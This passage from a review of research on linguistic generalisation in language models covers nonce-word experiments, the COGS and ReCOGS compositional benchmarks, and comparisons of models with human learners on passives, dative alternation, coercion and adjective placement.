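| RoBERTa | 79% | 67% | 54% | 45% | 40% |
| DistilBERT | 89% | 75% | 49% | 52% | 40% |
| Five further BERTs | 76–85% | 64–80% | 50–65% | 41–53% | 21–44% |

The models did reasonably well only when the sentence had the same subject-verb-object order as in training. Most scored at about chance on questions such as "Which [object] has the [subject] BLORKED?" On simple passives, every model except the original BERT scored below chance, meaning they tended to put the nouns in the wrong positions.

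Wilson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a template based on word order, in which the noun before the verb is the subject and the noun after it is the object. This template gives the wrong answer for passives. But a model that followed it strictly should score about as far below 50% on simple passives as it scored above 50% on active sentences. Only one model came close, with 80% on active sentences and 21% on passives. For the others, the template can be at most part of the explanation.

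Another possible explanation for the failure on passives is that the models may have treated BLORK as a verb with no passive, like "cost" (nobody says "Five dollars are cost by the ticket"). The original models' predictions for "cost" showed the same reversed pattern as those for BLORK. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) makes this explanation more plausible. It found that language models' judgements about which verbs can be passive depend partly on how a verb was used in training and partly on whether its meaning involves a change in the object. After hundreds of active sentences and no passives, a model might reasonably infer that BLORK has no passive. But this doesn't account for the failure on active questions, because even "cost" allows "What did the ticket cost?"

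### Can people do it?

Wilson and colleagues' only evidence that people would do better was their thought experiment. Wilson and Frank (2026) tested this with human participants in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*. Participants saw sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___" and dragged nouns into the gaps. In training, all the sentences were active, and participants learned from feedback which four nouns could be subjects and which four could be objects. The test phase added passive sentences and gave no feedback.

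In the first experiment, the subjects were white things and the objects were red things, a combination that fits no known English verb. People were slightly less accurate in the passive, but the statistical analysis strongly favoured voice having no effect. Every language model was clearly less accurate in the passive. The second experiment used buildings as subjects and vehicles as objects, which suits a few uncommon verbs such as "house" and "shelter". The results were the same. A third used people and drinks, which suits common verbs such as "drink" and "sip". Wilson and Frank report that the models succeeded only when they could give the new verb a meaning like that of an existing one.

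This is good evidence that people can extend a verb by its form alone. Human participants had also seen "blorked" only in the active, but they did not conclude that it had no passive, so it is harder to blame the models' failure on the lack of passive examples. The models included Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, which are newer than BERT, but the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this result whether much larger models have the general kind of knowledge.

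### Which sentence teaches a verb best?

All these experiments treat one training sentence as much like another. In a study of English verbs such as "give", Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, found that the choice of sentence matters. "Give" can appear in two constructions:

- Prepositional: Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna.
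- Double-object: Mikaylah gave Luna a treat.

Here the treat is the theme and Luna is the recipient. Some verbs allow only one construction. "I donated the book to the library" is fine, but "I donated the library the book" is odd. Children have to work out which constructions each verb allows, often without having heard the verb in both.

Misra and Kim trained small models, with 8.4 million parameters, on 4.2 million words spoken by adults to young children. Because they could check every training sentence, they found 26 verbs that occurred in only one of the two constructions. Of these, 12 allow both in ordinary English. The models accepted the missing construction more readily for those 12 than for the other 14. For example, "deliver" and "say" both occurred only in the prepositional construction, but English allows "She delivered them the box" and not "They said me hello". Apparently the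 models had picked up useful clues from the other words in the sentences.

They then added a new verb, "pilked", and trained only its vector on one example, a sentence containing "pilked" with a short introduction. They measured generalisation by computing the average probability of real sentences in the other construction, with "pilked" replacing the original verb. The models reproduced three findings from experiments with children. For example, like three-year-olds, they extended a verb more readily from the double-object to the prepositional construction than the other way round.

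Misra and Kim repeated the experiment with thousands of different training sentences and gave each sentence a score:

`score = recipient (0 to 4) + theme (0 to 4) + length`

The theme and the recipient each get a point for every feature that suits their position. English speakers tend to put pronouns, definite phrases and things already mentioned first. Recipients are also typically alive, and themes typically are not. The score also includes a length term, which is positive when the shorter phrase comes first and negative when it comes second. Its size is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the difference in words. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" gets all eight points for its features, and the three-word difference in length adds about 2.1, for a total of 10.1. "Mark pilked a cup with water her" gets none of those points and has the longer phrase first, so it scores −2.1.

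The higher the score, the more readily the models used "pilked" in the other construction. Misra and Kim tried all 127 alternative ways of assigning the points, and none predicted the models' behaviour as well. The phrase directly after the verb had the largest effect, about three times that of the second phrase.

Misra and Kim use a theory called statistical preemption to explain why a very natural example of one construction encourages use of the other. If someone says "Jenny pilked a ball with stars to me", a listener may suspect that the verb doesn't allow the more natural "Jenny pilked me a ball with stars", because the speaker didn't use it. "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants" gives no reason for that suspicion, because the prepositional construction is the natural choice there. The models' behaviour fits this account, but nobody has yet tested the predictions about children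 that Misra and Kim derive from it.

COGS gives each controlled word one fixed exposure example, so it can't measure how much a model's score depends on the choice of sentence. T5 might have learned more from a different sentence about the hedgehog.

### Classes before individual verbs

A model can only place a new word in a group of similar words if it has already formed that group. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied when such groups appear, using 450 saved copies of GPT-2 small from different stages of pretraining. They compared verbs that use "to" to mark a recipient, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". A trained model predicts words such as "public" or "family" after "gave it to the", and words such as "airport" after "went to the". They also compared verbs such as "meet" and "speak" with verbs such as "spray" and "load"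 in phrases containing "with".

For each pair of verbs, they measured the difference between the model's predictions A and B for the next word:

`difference = ½ KL(A, M) + ½ KL(B, M), where M = (A + B) / 2`

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two verbs lead to identical predictions. If the model learned each verb separately, its predictions for all the verbs should first diverge from one another, and the classes should emerge later. A simple program that only counted which words followed each verb showed this pattern.

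In GPT-2, the "give" and "go" classes separated about 50 training steps before the verbs within each class began to differ. For the other two classes, both differences appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class then kept diverging until the end of training. Jian and Manning conclude that abstraction comes before knowledge of individual verbs.

The lead of 50 steps is tiny in a training run of 400,000, and it may partly depend on how each was measured. Jian and Manning detected classes with a statistical test that can pick up small but consistent differences, but they dated differences within a class from a visible rise in the average. The firmer finding is that classes never appeared later than individual differences. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that BERT had learned the agreement rule but had trouble applying it to rare verbs, since in both cases the model learned the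 general pattern early and took longer to fit each word into it.

### A hypothesis about hedgehogs

If networks form such orderly groups, why do they fail on hedgehogs in new positions? McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose an answer. Their experiments concern the way networks store sentences. They tested whether a network's internal vectors fit a formula that combines each word with its role:

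`sentence vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b`

Each f is a vector for a word, and each r is a vector for a role such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then convert the sum into the network's format. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with vectors from such a formula, its accuracy on six tasks fell by less than 2.5 points on average. They could also edit the vectors to move "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model then responded as if it had read the changed sentence.

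The formula even worked for combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it. For example, when they fitted it without any sentence that had "scientist" as the subject, it still predicted the network's vectors for such sentences. But the network's pretraining data surely contained many sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The experiment therefore shows that the network's representations are systematic, but not that it could handle a combination that was absent from its pretraining data.

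McCoy and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain the results on COGS, because networks may develop compositional representations only for the combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that learns one vector for each word. In its vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". If the training text had never contained "queen", nothing in training would have moved its vector to the right place, and the sum would have failed even if the other vectors were well organised.

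McCoy and colleagues leave this hypothesis for future work to test. The analogy with word2vec is also imperfect. Word2vec looks up a stored vector for each word, whereas a Transformer processes "hedgehog" and "cat" with the same layers, so what it learns about "cat" as an object could carry over to "hedgehog". T5 also got one sentence containing w0, while word2vec in the example gets none containing "queen". BERT's success with new nouns and verbs shows that one sentence is sometimes enough to learn a suitable vector for a new word.

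Researchers could test the idea on COGS with an experiment based on Misra and Kim's method. After fine-tuning, they could place the vector for w0 among those of familiar nouns and see whether T5 can then use w0 as an object. If it can, the main problem would be that one exposure example had left the vector in the wrong place. If it still fails, the problem would be how the network combines a word with a role that word has never had.

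## Is exposure during pretraining a flaw in the test or fair evidence?

Whether exposure during pretraining is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. Exposure spoils a test of whether a model can use a word in a position where that word never appeared in its training data. It does much less harm to a test of whether a model can work out logical forms for English it already knows, and the model may need that exposure to handle some sentence structures. Kim and colleagues care mainly about the first kind of test and Jabbar and colleagues about the second, so they disagree less about new words than they first seem to.

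### The argument for strict control

T5's pretraining involved no logical forms, so one could argue that COGS withholds enough as long as "hedgehog" never appears as an object in the fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues reply that this would test whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words are distributed differently in training and testing. The original question was instead whether a learner who knows what "X saw Y" means can, through their knowledge of language, also understand "Y saw X" without having come across it. In their view, this can't be tested properly once the learner has had any explicit evidence about "Y saw X", even in plain text.

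They describe this as an argument from principle, which would hold even if exposure made no difference to the scores. Their experiments with replaced words examine whether exposure affects the scores.

They don't think one control suits every purpose, however:

- To find out how a model copes with everyday unknown words, new character strings are enough.
- Anyone who plans to add tokens to the vocabulary should test new embeddings.
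- To find out whether a network works like a classical system of symbols and rules, researchers should try several kinds of replacement and check that the scores stay the same.

T5 did moderately well by the first standard and badly by the other two. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether people would meet the third standard or whether a model should. They add that new embeddings have no obvious counterpart in experiments on people.

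### The argument for fair tests

Jabbar and colleagues worry about tests that require a conclusion the training data do not support. Most English adjectives that can follow "is" ("The cat is sleepy") can also come before a noun ("the sleepy cat"), but "asleep" can't. A learner who has seen an adjective only after "is" can't tell which kind it is.

This idea of fairness comes from Geiger, Cases and colleagues, who argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) that a test should give models enough data to support the generalisation it requires. Wu and colleagues later suggested that one structural type in COGS is not strictly fair. The training sentences contain phrases like "on the plate" only inside objects, but the test puts them inside subjects. A learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases belong only in objects, since real languages treat subjects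 and objects differently in many ways.

Jabbar and colleagues compare the type that tests prepositional phrases in subjects with the two lexical types in which "Paula" appears in training only in isolation. They argue that to use "Paula" in a sentence, a learner needs to infer only that it is a name. The learner can infer this from its logical form, and the other names show where names can go. Recognising that "on the plate" belongs with other prepositional phrases doesn't help in the same way, because none of them appears in a subject during training. They conclude that only the task with names is well posed.

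### Changing the evidence about a name

They tested this account on small Transformers trained from scratch on ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues' revised version of the benchmark. In ReCOGS, a name or common noun in isolation has a logical form like this one, which roughly means "a is Paula":

`LAMBDA a . Paula(a)`

For one experiment, they gave "Paula" the form of an intransitive verb, as if "to paula" were something that happens to a:

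`LAMBDA a . LAMBDA e . Paula(e) AND theme(e, a)`

In two other experiments, they kept the normal form but removed every training sentence with a name as its subject in one, and every training sentence with a name as an object in the other. This made the training set smaller, so they doubled the number of passes through it in the experiment without names as subjects.

| Training data | "Paula" as subject | "Paula" as object |
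|---|---|---|
| Standard ReCOGS | 92% | 81% |
| "Paula" has a verb's logical form | 3% | 19% |
| No names as subjects | 22% | 40% |
| No names as objects | 85% | 62% |

The second row is strong evidence that the model relies on the logical form to determine what kind of word "Paula" is. The average cosine similarity between the model's vectors for "Paula" and the other names also fell, from 0.068 with the normal form to 0.009 with the verb's form, though even 0.068 is low for a model that usually used the name correctly. But the experiment didn't just remove the evidence that "Paula" is a name. It replaced it with misleading evidence that "Paula" works like a verb, which gives a learner good reason not to treat it as a name.

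The last two rows give the account only partial support. When no name appeared as an object in training, the model was still right on 62% of the sentences with "Paula" as an object. If a learner had to see a category in a position before using it there, this score should have been close to zero. The model probably did better because common nouns, which did appear as objects, have the same kind of logical form as names in ReCOGS, so it could treat names like common nouns. Jabbar and colleagues can't explain why removing names from subject position reduced accuracy on objects more than removing them from object position did.

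### Prepositional phrases in subjects

They then studied phrases like "on the plate", first training a small BERT model from scratch on the ReCOGS sentences without their logical forms. They gave it sentences with the preposition missing, such as "Emma ate the cake ___ the table" and "The cake ___ the table burned", and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. The most likely preposition had an average surprisal of 0.89 in objects and 5.35 in subjects, so the model gave it a probability at least 20 times lower in subjects. The model had therefore learned from the sentences alone that these phrases belong in objects.

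When subjects with "beside" phrases were added to the training data, while "in" and "on" still appeared only inside objects, accuracy on phrases in subjects rose from 4% to 87%. Test sentences with "beside" can't account for all of this gain. If they made up a third of the test and the model got all of them right, it would need about 80% accuracy on the others to reach 87%.

Finally, Jabbar and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained T5-base on ReCOGS. It scored 76% on the same structural type, compared with the 0% they list for Wu and colleagues' Transformer, which was trained from scratch. Ordinary English text is full of subjects such as "the cake on the table", so the missing pattern was in T5's pretraining data. Jabbar and colleagues consider this help legitimate as long as the pretraining data contain no direct or indirect evidence of how sentences map to logical forms. They think this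 is a safe assumption for T5, because the paper introducing it appeared in October 2019, a year before COGS. The same argument doesn't hold for models pretrained on more recent web text, which may include COGS itself.

T5 also scored 96% with "Paula" as a subject and 91% with "Paula" as an object. Jabbar and colleagues compare these scores with 87% and 50% for the model trained from scratch, but the model they trained from scratch themselves scored 92% and 81%. Pretraining therefore helps less with names than their comparison suggests.

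### T5's score of zero on the original COGS

The 76% is surprising because pretraining had not helped with this type before. In Wu and colleagues' overview of published results on the original COGS, T5 scores 0% on both phrases in subjects and deeper clauses, and 9% on deeper prepositional phrases. Kim and colleagues, whose T5 models averaged 0% to 5% on the structural types, wrote that pretraining alone was not known to help meaningfully with them.

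The notation is part of the reason. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so the same phrase gets different numbers in an object and in a subject:

Training: Emma ate the cake on the table.

`*cake(x3) ; *table(x6) ; eat.agent(x1, Emma) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)`

Test: The cake on the table burned.

`*cake(x1) ; *table(x4) ; cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

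The label `nmod` marks a phrase that modifies a noun. In training, its variables always have fairly high numbers, and it never comes first after the nouns with asterisks. The test requires both a low number and first place. Wu and colleagues' models never put `nmod` in that position, so they had learned a restriction unrelated to meaning.

ReCOGS replaces the position numbers with random ones and uses the same number throughout for the same person, thing or event. It also separates verbs from roles and treats names like nouns. "Mia ate a cake" changes as follows:

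COGS: `eat.agent(x1, Mia) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake(x3)`

ReCOGS: `Mia(3) ; cake(21) ; eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21)`

The scoring accepts any consistent renumbering and any order of the terms.

Wu and colleagues also changed the training data. They included each example with five different sets of numbers and joined some examples into longer ones, which increased the training set from 24,155 items to 135,547. They also moved some objects with modifiers to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", and inserted the filler word "um". Moving an object puts a phrase like "in the tent" near the start of the sentence, where subjects usually are, although the object is still an object. In the original notation, moving objects and inserting "um" were enough to raise a Transformer's accuracy on phrases in subjects from 0% to 20.5%.

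| Accuracy on phrases in subjects | COGS | ReCOGS |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0% | 0–5% |
| Pretrained T5 | 0% | 76% |

Neither pretraining nor the revised benchmark was enough alone. The likely explanation is that T5 had learned in pretraining that subjects can contain such phrases but could not apply this in the COGS notation. However, the two T5 scores come from different groups that trained it differently, and nobody appears to have tested the revisions one at a time on T5. We therefore don't know how much of the gain came from the new notation and how much from the extra sentences.

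### Can indirect evidence be enough?

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reject the conclusion that the task with phrases is badly posed. They argue that Jabbar and colleagues showed only that it is harder than the task with names. They point out that adding "beside" to subjects turns a structural test into a lexical one, because the model then only has to treat "in" and "on" like "beside".

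Their own experiment never put a prepositional phrase in a subject. It added other kinds of noun phrase, in both subject and object position, to a version of COGS with slightly different notation. Each row of the table also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, but 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
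| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

The tenses served as a check, because they don't add variety to noun phrases, and they made no clear difference. The artificial phrases are less convincing because, in "the dog a2 a deck", an invented word links two nouns just as "on" does, and the logical form differs only in its label. But accuracy had already reached about 70% without them, so a model trained from scratch can learn to put a phrase in a new position without seeing it there, if the training data contain enough evidence for treating subjects and objects alike.

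The original COGS gives little such reason, which is a problem for other kinds of learner too. The grammar-based system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* solved every other type but got 0% on phrases in subjects. Its training data had no examples in which a noun with such a phrase came before the verb.

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, analysed the training data without training a model. They calculated what share of the test sentences would follow from the data if a learner treated certain things as equivalent. For words that switch between roles, as "hedgehog" does, the share rose from 0% to nearly 100% once the learner treated agents, themes and recipients as the same kind of slot. This also raised the share for prepositional phrases in subjects from 60% to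 92%. The two tasks therefore rest partly on the same assumption, though COGS supports it much better for nouns, hundreds of which appear in both positions. For words seen only in isolation, such as "Paula", the share stayed at 0% until the learner also grouped words by class, which agrees with Jabbar and colleagues' account of the task with names.

### Removing the evidence from pretraining

A third option is to pretrain a model on text without the combinations in question. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) trained small LSTMs and Transformers on 15 filtered versions of an 83-million-token Wikipedia corpus. One filter removed every sentence with a prepositional phrase in its subject. The test was whether the models then assigned a higher probability to "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" than to "A sketch of lights don't appear". Other filters, closer to the lexical types in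 COGS, removed certain nouns only where they were subjects, or certain verbs only where they were passive.

Most filters reduced accuracy on the matching test only slightly, but a few, including the one for prepositional phrases, caused a clear loss. So for ordinary words, a model may not need to have seen the exact combination, which weakens the suspicion that T5 succeeds with "hedgehog" by remembering it as an object. But the nouns and verbs still appeared elsewhere in the text, possibly many times, and choosing between two sentences is much easier than writing a logical form.

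Generalising to invented words may be harder. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that inserted nonce words into training text. The models learned from direct evidence, such as a sentence in which the new word is the subject of "loves herself", but failed to generalise from indirect evidence. By contrast, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites several findings that models learn grammatical patterns that are rare or absent in their training data. Models thus seem to learn more from indirect evidence about patterns in the language as a whole than about a word that barely appears in their training data.

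### Would people generalise?

Kim and Smolensky (2024) defend ambiguous tests in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*. They argue that when the training data allow two conclusions, the purpose of the test is to reveal which one a learner tends to draw. The field lacked evidence that people draw the conclusion scored as correct in COGS.

English-speaking adults learned a language with eight invented words: five shape names, two verbs and one adjective. The verb came first and the adjective followed its noun, unlike in English. Participants watched short videos of shapes hitting one another or hopping, and typed descriptions, with a list of the words always on screen. In the 20 training examples, the adjective only modified the object of a sentence. Four of the 14 test videos required it to modify the subject, and participants got no feedback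 on these.

In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue", and participants who had learned the language gave the expected answer on the new structures 88% of the time. They might have been copying English, which allows "the blue star" in any position. The second experiment therefore used an adjective for a shape that cracks as a result of the collision. English can express such a result for an object, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but not for a subject, so "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted the man. Participants still gave the expected answer 68% of the time. Of the successful learners, 47% always extended the adjective to subjects, and only 13% never did.

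Jabbar and colleagues object that these adults were highly pretrained. Unlike a network trained from scratch, they already knew a language and could learn quickly from a few examples. Jabbar and colleagues also doubt that the second experiment ruled out help from English, because a participant could have meant "The broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. The participants' explanations give this doubt some support, as many wrote only "broken" or "break" when asked what the word meant. Kim and Smolensky caution that such answers don't reveal what grammar a person had in mind.

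The results also cover only the participants who learned the language well enough for Kim and Smolensky to include them, which was 38% in the first experiment and 49% in the second. The experiments used an adjective instead of a prepositional phrase because only about 10% of people had learned the language in pilots with prepositional phrases. The study makes it reasonable to want models to extend modifiers to subjects, but it doesn't establish that a learner without any earlier language would do so.

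### What this means for the results on new words

In Kim and colleagues' view, only the tests with replaced words are evidence of whether T5 can learn a word from one example and use it in a new position, so its 96% on the lexical types with ordinary words doesn't show that it can. The tests with replaced words suggest that this ability is limited with new spellings and much weaker with new embeddings.

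Jabbar and colleagues consider the 96% a legitimate result because pretraining didn't show T5 how to write logical forms. But the model was already familiar with the words that were new to the task. Jabbar and colleagues acknowledge that T5 may have seen the withheld uses of those words in pretraining, and they didn't test a pretrained model on invented words. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the 96% measures how well T5 learns new words.

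T5 did much worse with invented nouns than with "hedgehog", and this result counts as evidence on both views. The logical form for "A bahufowu ate the cake" identifies "bahufowu" as a noun, and hundreds of other nouns show that nouns can be objects. Jabbar and colleagues require this kind of evidence for a fair test, and the model gets the same evidence for w0.

Their standard is harder to apply to verbs. As with BLORK, active sentences alone don't show whether an invented verb has a passive, so some of T5's errors on new verbs could be due to this ambiguity.

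Psychologists' experiments with nonce words combine the two positions, because the participants know their language well and only the word is new. The closest equivalent for a model is to keep its pretraining and replace the word with an invented spelling.

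## Do large models cope when the new word is introduced in the prompt?

Large models from 2025 and 2026 can often work out roughly what a new word means from a definition or a sentence in the prompt. The newest ones differ most clearly from people in using new words too freely, the opposite of T5's failure. But nobody appears to have tested them on COGS or SCAN with invented words, so we can't tell directly whether they still have T5's difficulty.

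Unlike fine-tuning, learning from a prompt changes none of the model's parameters. T5 was trained on the exposure example for "bahufowu" hundreds of times, and each pass adjusted its parameters. When a prompt introduces the word, the model processes the sentence once, and its layers use that sentence when the word appears again. The word has to be introduced again in each new conversation. Ordinary pretraining doesn't specifically target this skill, but researchers have since designed training methods that do, such as Minnow.

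A new word in a prompt is like the new character strings that Kim, Linzen and Smolensky gave T5, because the tokenizer splits both into familiar pieces. Prompting can't reproduce their harder condition, which used new embeddings, because a user can't type a token that isn't in the model's vocabulary.

### Early tests

Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *WINODICT*, built a test from sentences in which one word decides what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. They replaced the deciding word with an invented one and added a definition:

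- Definition, in short: to plest something is to fear it or to want to avoid it.
- Test: The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they plested violence.

The 496 test items use invented words with English-like spelling, and the model has to recognise "plested" as a form of "plest". To get an answer, Eisenschlos and colleagues put each of the two candidates in place of the pronoun and compared how probable the model found everything after it:

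`score = ln P(rest + definition | start + candidate 1) − ln P(rest + definition | start + candidate 2)`

The items come from two older collections, Winograd and WinoGrande. A positive score counts as choosing candidate 1, and guessing gets 50% right. The table shows the best model from each family, given five solved examples in the prompt.

| | Winograd, original word | Winograd, invented word | WinoGrande, original word | WinoGrande, invented word |
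|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 95.6% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 91.1% | 72.9% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| People | 96.5% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 83.3% |

PaLM lost about 17 points on each collection. People lost 5 points on the first and 11 on the second, but the two human scores compared for each collection come from different studies. The new scores come from only ten volunteers, who did not have to be native speakers.

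PaLM seems to lose accuracy mostly because it has trouble applying the definition, and little because of the strange spelling. When Eisenschlos and colleagues gave synonyms instead of the definition, accuracy with invented words rose to 88.4% on Winograd and 78.2% on WinoGrande, only 3 to 5 points below the score for the original words with the same synonyms. The number of tokens in the invented word had no clear effect. Similarly, long strings had been no harder for T5 than short ones. The longest definitions were clearly the hardest for PaLM to use.

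Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 further items to check whether PaLM was solving the task by finding an existing English word that fits the definition. These items use meanings that have no single English word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time (Spanish "estrenar"). PaLM scored 76% on them, close to its result on the main test.

The second early study, *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues, 2024), tested words used as the wrong part of speech. English speakers can turn almost any noun into a verb. The researchers asked five models 3,069 questions such as "If I asked you to day it, do I want you to day it?", comparing ordinary verbs, words from other parts of speech and invented words such as "theord".

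Using a word as an unusual part of speech lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 1 point and GPT-3.5's by 8. Among the open models, accuracy fell by 1 point for Mistral 7B, 3 for Llama 2 70B and 7 for Falcon 40B, excluding replies that were neither yes nor no. Invented words were no harder than real words used as an unusual part of speech.

However, this test is much easier than COGS. The answer to "If I asked you to X it, do I want you to X it?" is yes whatever X is, so a model can answer by matching the two halves of the question. The result shows that a good model can still answer correctly when the question contains an odd word, but it is weak evidence that the model has worked out how to use the word.

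### Sipping the glempkit

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Claire Bonial and three colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports the most detailed test of newer models. It covers two opposing habits of human speakers.

Coercion lets speakers use words in new ways, because listeners reinterpret a word to fit its sentence. Nobody can drink a bottle, so "I drank the bottle" must refer to what was in it. Statistical preemption, the theory that Misra and Kim used to explain their results with "pilked", restrains speakers from such new uses. For example, a child who keeps hearing "went" eventually stops saying "goed".

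To test coercion, Bonial and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of short passages. In one passage of each pair, four sentences show that an invented noun names a container. For example, someone rinses a glempkit, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim. The last sentence is "Then he sipped the glempkit." In the other passage, the noun names a substance, which someone blends with milk and spreads on dough, and the last sentence is "Then he chipped the tropmir." Speakers find it much easier to use a container's name for its contents than the reverse, so the glempkit passage should sound more natural.

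Most of the models were given each pair of passages in both orders and chose one passage each time. For two models, the researchers instead counted the passage with lower surprisal as the model's choice. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Method | Real words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Choice | | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | Surprisal | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | Choice | 90% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training | Surprisal | 80% | 65% |
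| GPT-4o-mini | Choice | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Choice | 66% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Choice | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Choice | 82% | 49% |

Qwen3-32B kept nearly all of its preference when the words were new, and GPT-5.4 kept most of its own. The human figure comes from two annotators, who scored 98% and 90%. With 60 pairs, scores of 60% or less are hard to tell from guessing, so the last four models in the table may not have understood the new nouns well enough to show any preference.

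Bonial and colleagues conclude that better performance comes from scale. They point out that DeepSeek V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, which would explain why it did no better than small models. The scoring method may also matter. The two models scored by surprisal did well for their size, and the Llama model scored that way beat its instruction-trained counterpart by 12 points. These figures do not separate the effect of scale from that of the scoring method, because GPT-5.4 was scored only by its choices and Qwen3-32B only by surprisal.

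The experiment also tests something different from the hedgehog problem. "Glempkit" is the object of a verb in all four introductory sentences and in the last one, but in the last one the noun must take on a different sense. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B can evidently build up a meaning for a new word and then adapt it, which is more than COGS requires. But the experiment doesn't show whether they could use the word in a grammatical position it never had in the prompt.

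### The asneld cat

For preemption, Bonial and colleagues used several adjectives beginning with "a-" that can't come before their noun, including "afraid", "awake" and Jabbar and colleagues' example, "asleep". The adjectives' meaning probably doesn't cause the restriction, since "the sleeping cat" and "the frightened cat" are fine.

Each of these adjectives was paired with a near-synonym of the ordinary kind. The models chose between a sentence with the adjective before the noun and one with the adjective in a clause after it. In the invented version, "asneld" replaced "asleep" and "blelming" replaced "sleeping":

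- The asneld cat purred softly on the cushion.
- The cat that was asneld purred softly on the cushion.

The human figures come from Boyd and Goldberg's 2011 experiment, in which people produced sentences themselves. The table shows how often people or models put the adjective before the noun.

| | Real, "asleep" type | Real, ordinary | Invented, "asneld" type | Invented, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
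| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

With real adjectives, all five models respected the restriction, GPT-5.4 more strictly than people did. With invented ones, people still avoided "the asneld cat" to some extent, though their gap between the two kinds of adjective shrank from 58 points to 26. The models' gaps came close to zero or reversed. GPT-5.4's reversal amounts to four answers out of 40, so the safest reading is that it applied no restriction.

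The results for the two models scored by surprisal are harder to interpret. With real adjectives, both nearly always assigned lower surprisal to the longer sentence, whichever adjective it contained, so this comparison could not show whether they distinguished the two types. A finer measure showed that they assigned unusually high surprisal to "the asleep cat". With invented adjectives, they assigned lower surprisal to the version with the adjective before the noun more often for the "asneld" type than for the ordinary type, by 45 and 55 points. Part of this difference could come from the invented words themselves, because "blelming" looks like a verb form, and "the cat that was blelming" sounds natural with "blelming" read as a verb.

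To test whether the models had failed to recognise that "asneld" resembles "asleep", Bonial and colleagues asked three of them directly whether each invented adjective belonged to the restricted kind. GPT-5.4 recognised 95% of the "asneld" type, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash recognised all of them. The three models also correctly classified about 90% to 100% of the ordinary adjectives. They could therefore sort the words when asked directly, but did not use the distinction when choosing a sentence.

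The results for people and models are only roughly comparable, because the people produced sentences while the models chose between them, and Boyd and Goldberg used 20 items while the models got 40. Bonial and colleagues therefore compare only the direction and size of the gaps. Boyd and Goldberg also found that people avoided putting a new adjective before the noun more strongly after hearing it once or twice in the other position. The models were given no such examples, and it would be worth testing whether these would change their choices.

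By the standard of human speakers, the models use the new word too freely. People had no more information about "asneld" than the models did, but their knowledge of English made them hesitate over "the asneld cat". The phrase may not be a mistake, since most English adjectives can come before a noun and nothing in the prompt rules this out for "asneld".

On COGS, T5 extended new words to too few positions, whereas GPT-5.4 extends a new adjective to a position that speakers partly avoid. COGS could not detect such overextension, because nearly all of its items give credit for extending a word and none gives credit for avoiding a position. A model that used every new word wherever its part of speech can go would therefore do very well on the lexical types.

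### Verbs of giving and verbs of moving

The third experiment returns to the prepositional and double-object constructions. Verbs of giving, such as "give", "sell" and "hand", allow both. Verbs of moving something along, such as "pull" and "push", allow only the prepositional one, so "pulled the trailer to me" is fine but "pulled me the trailer" is odd.

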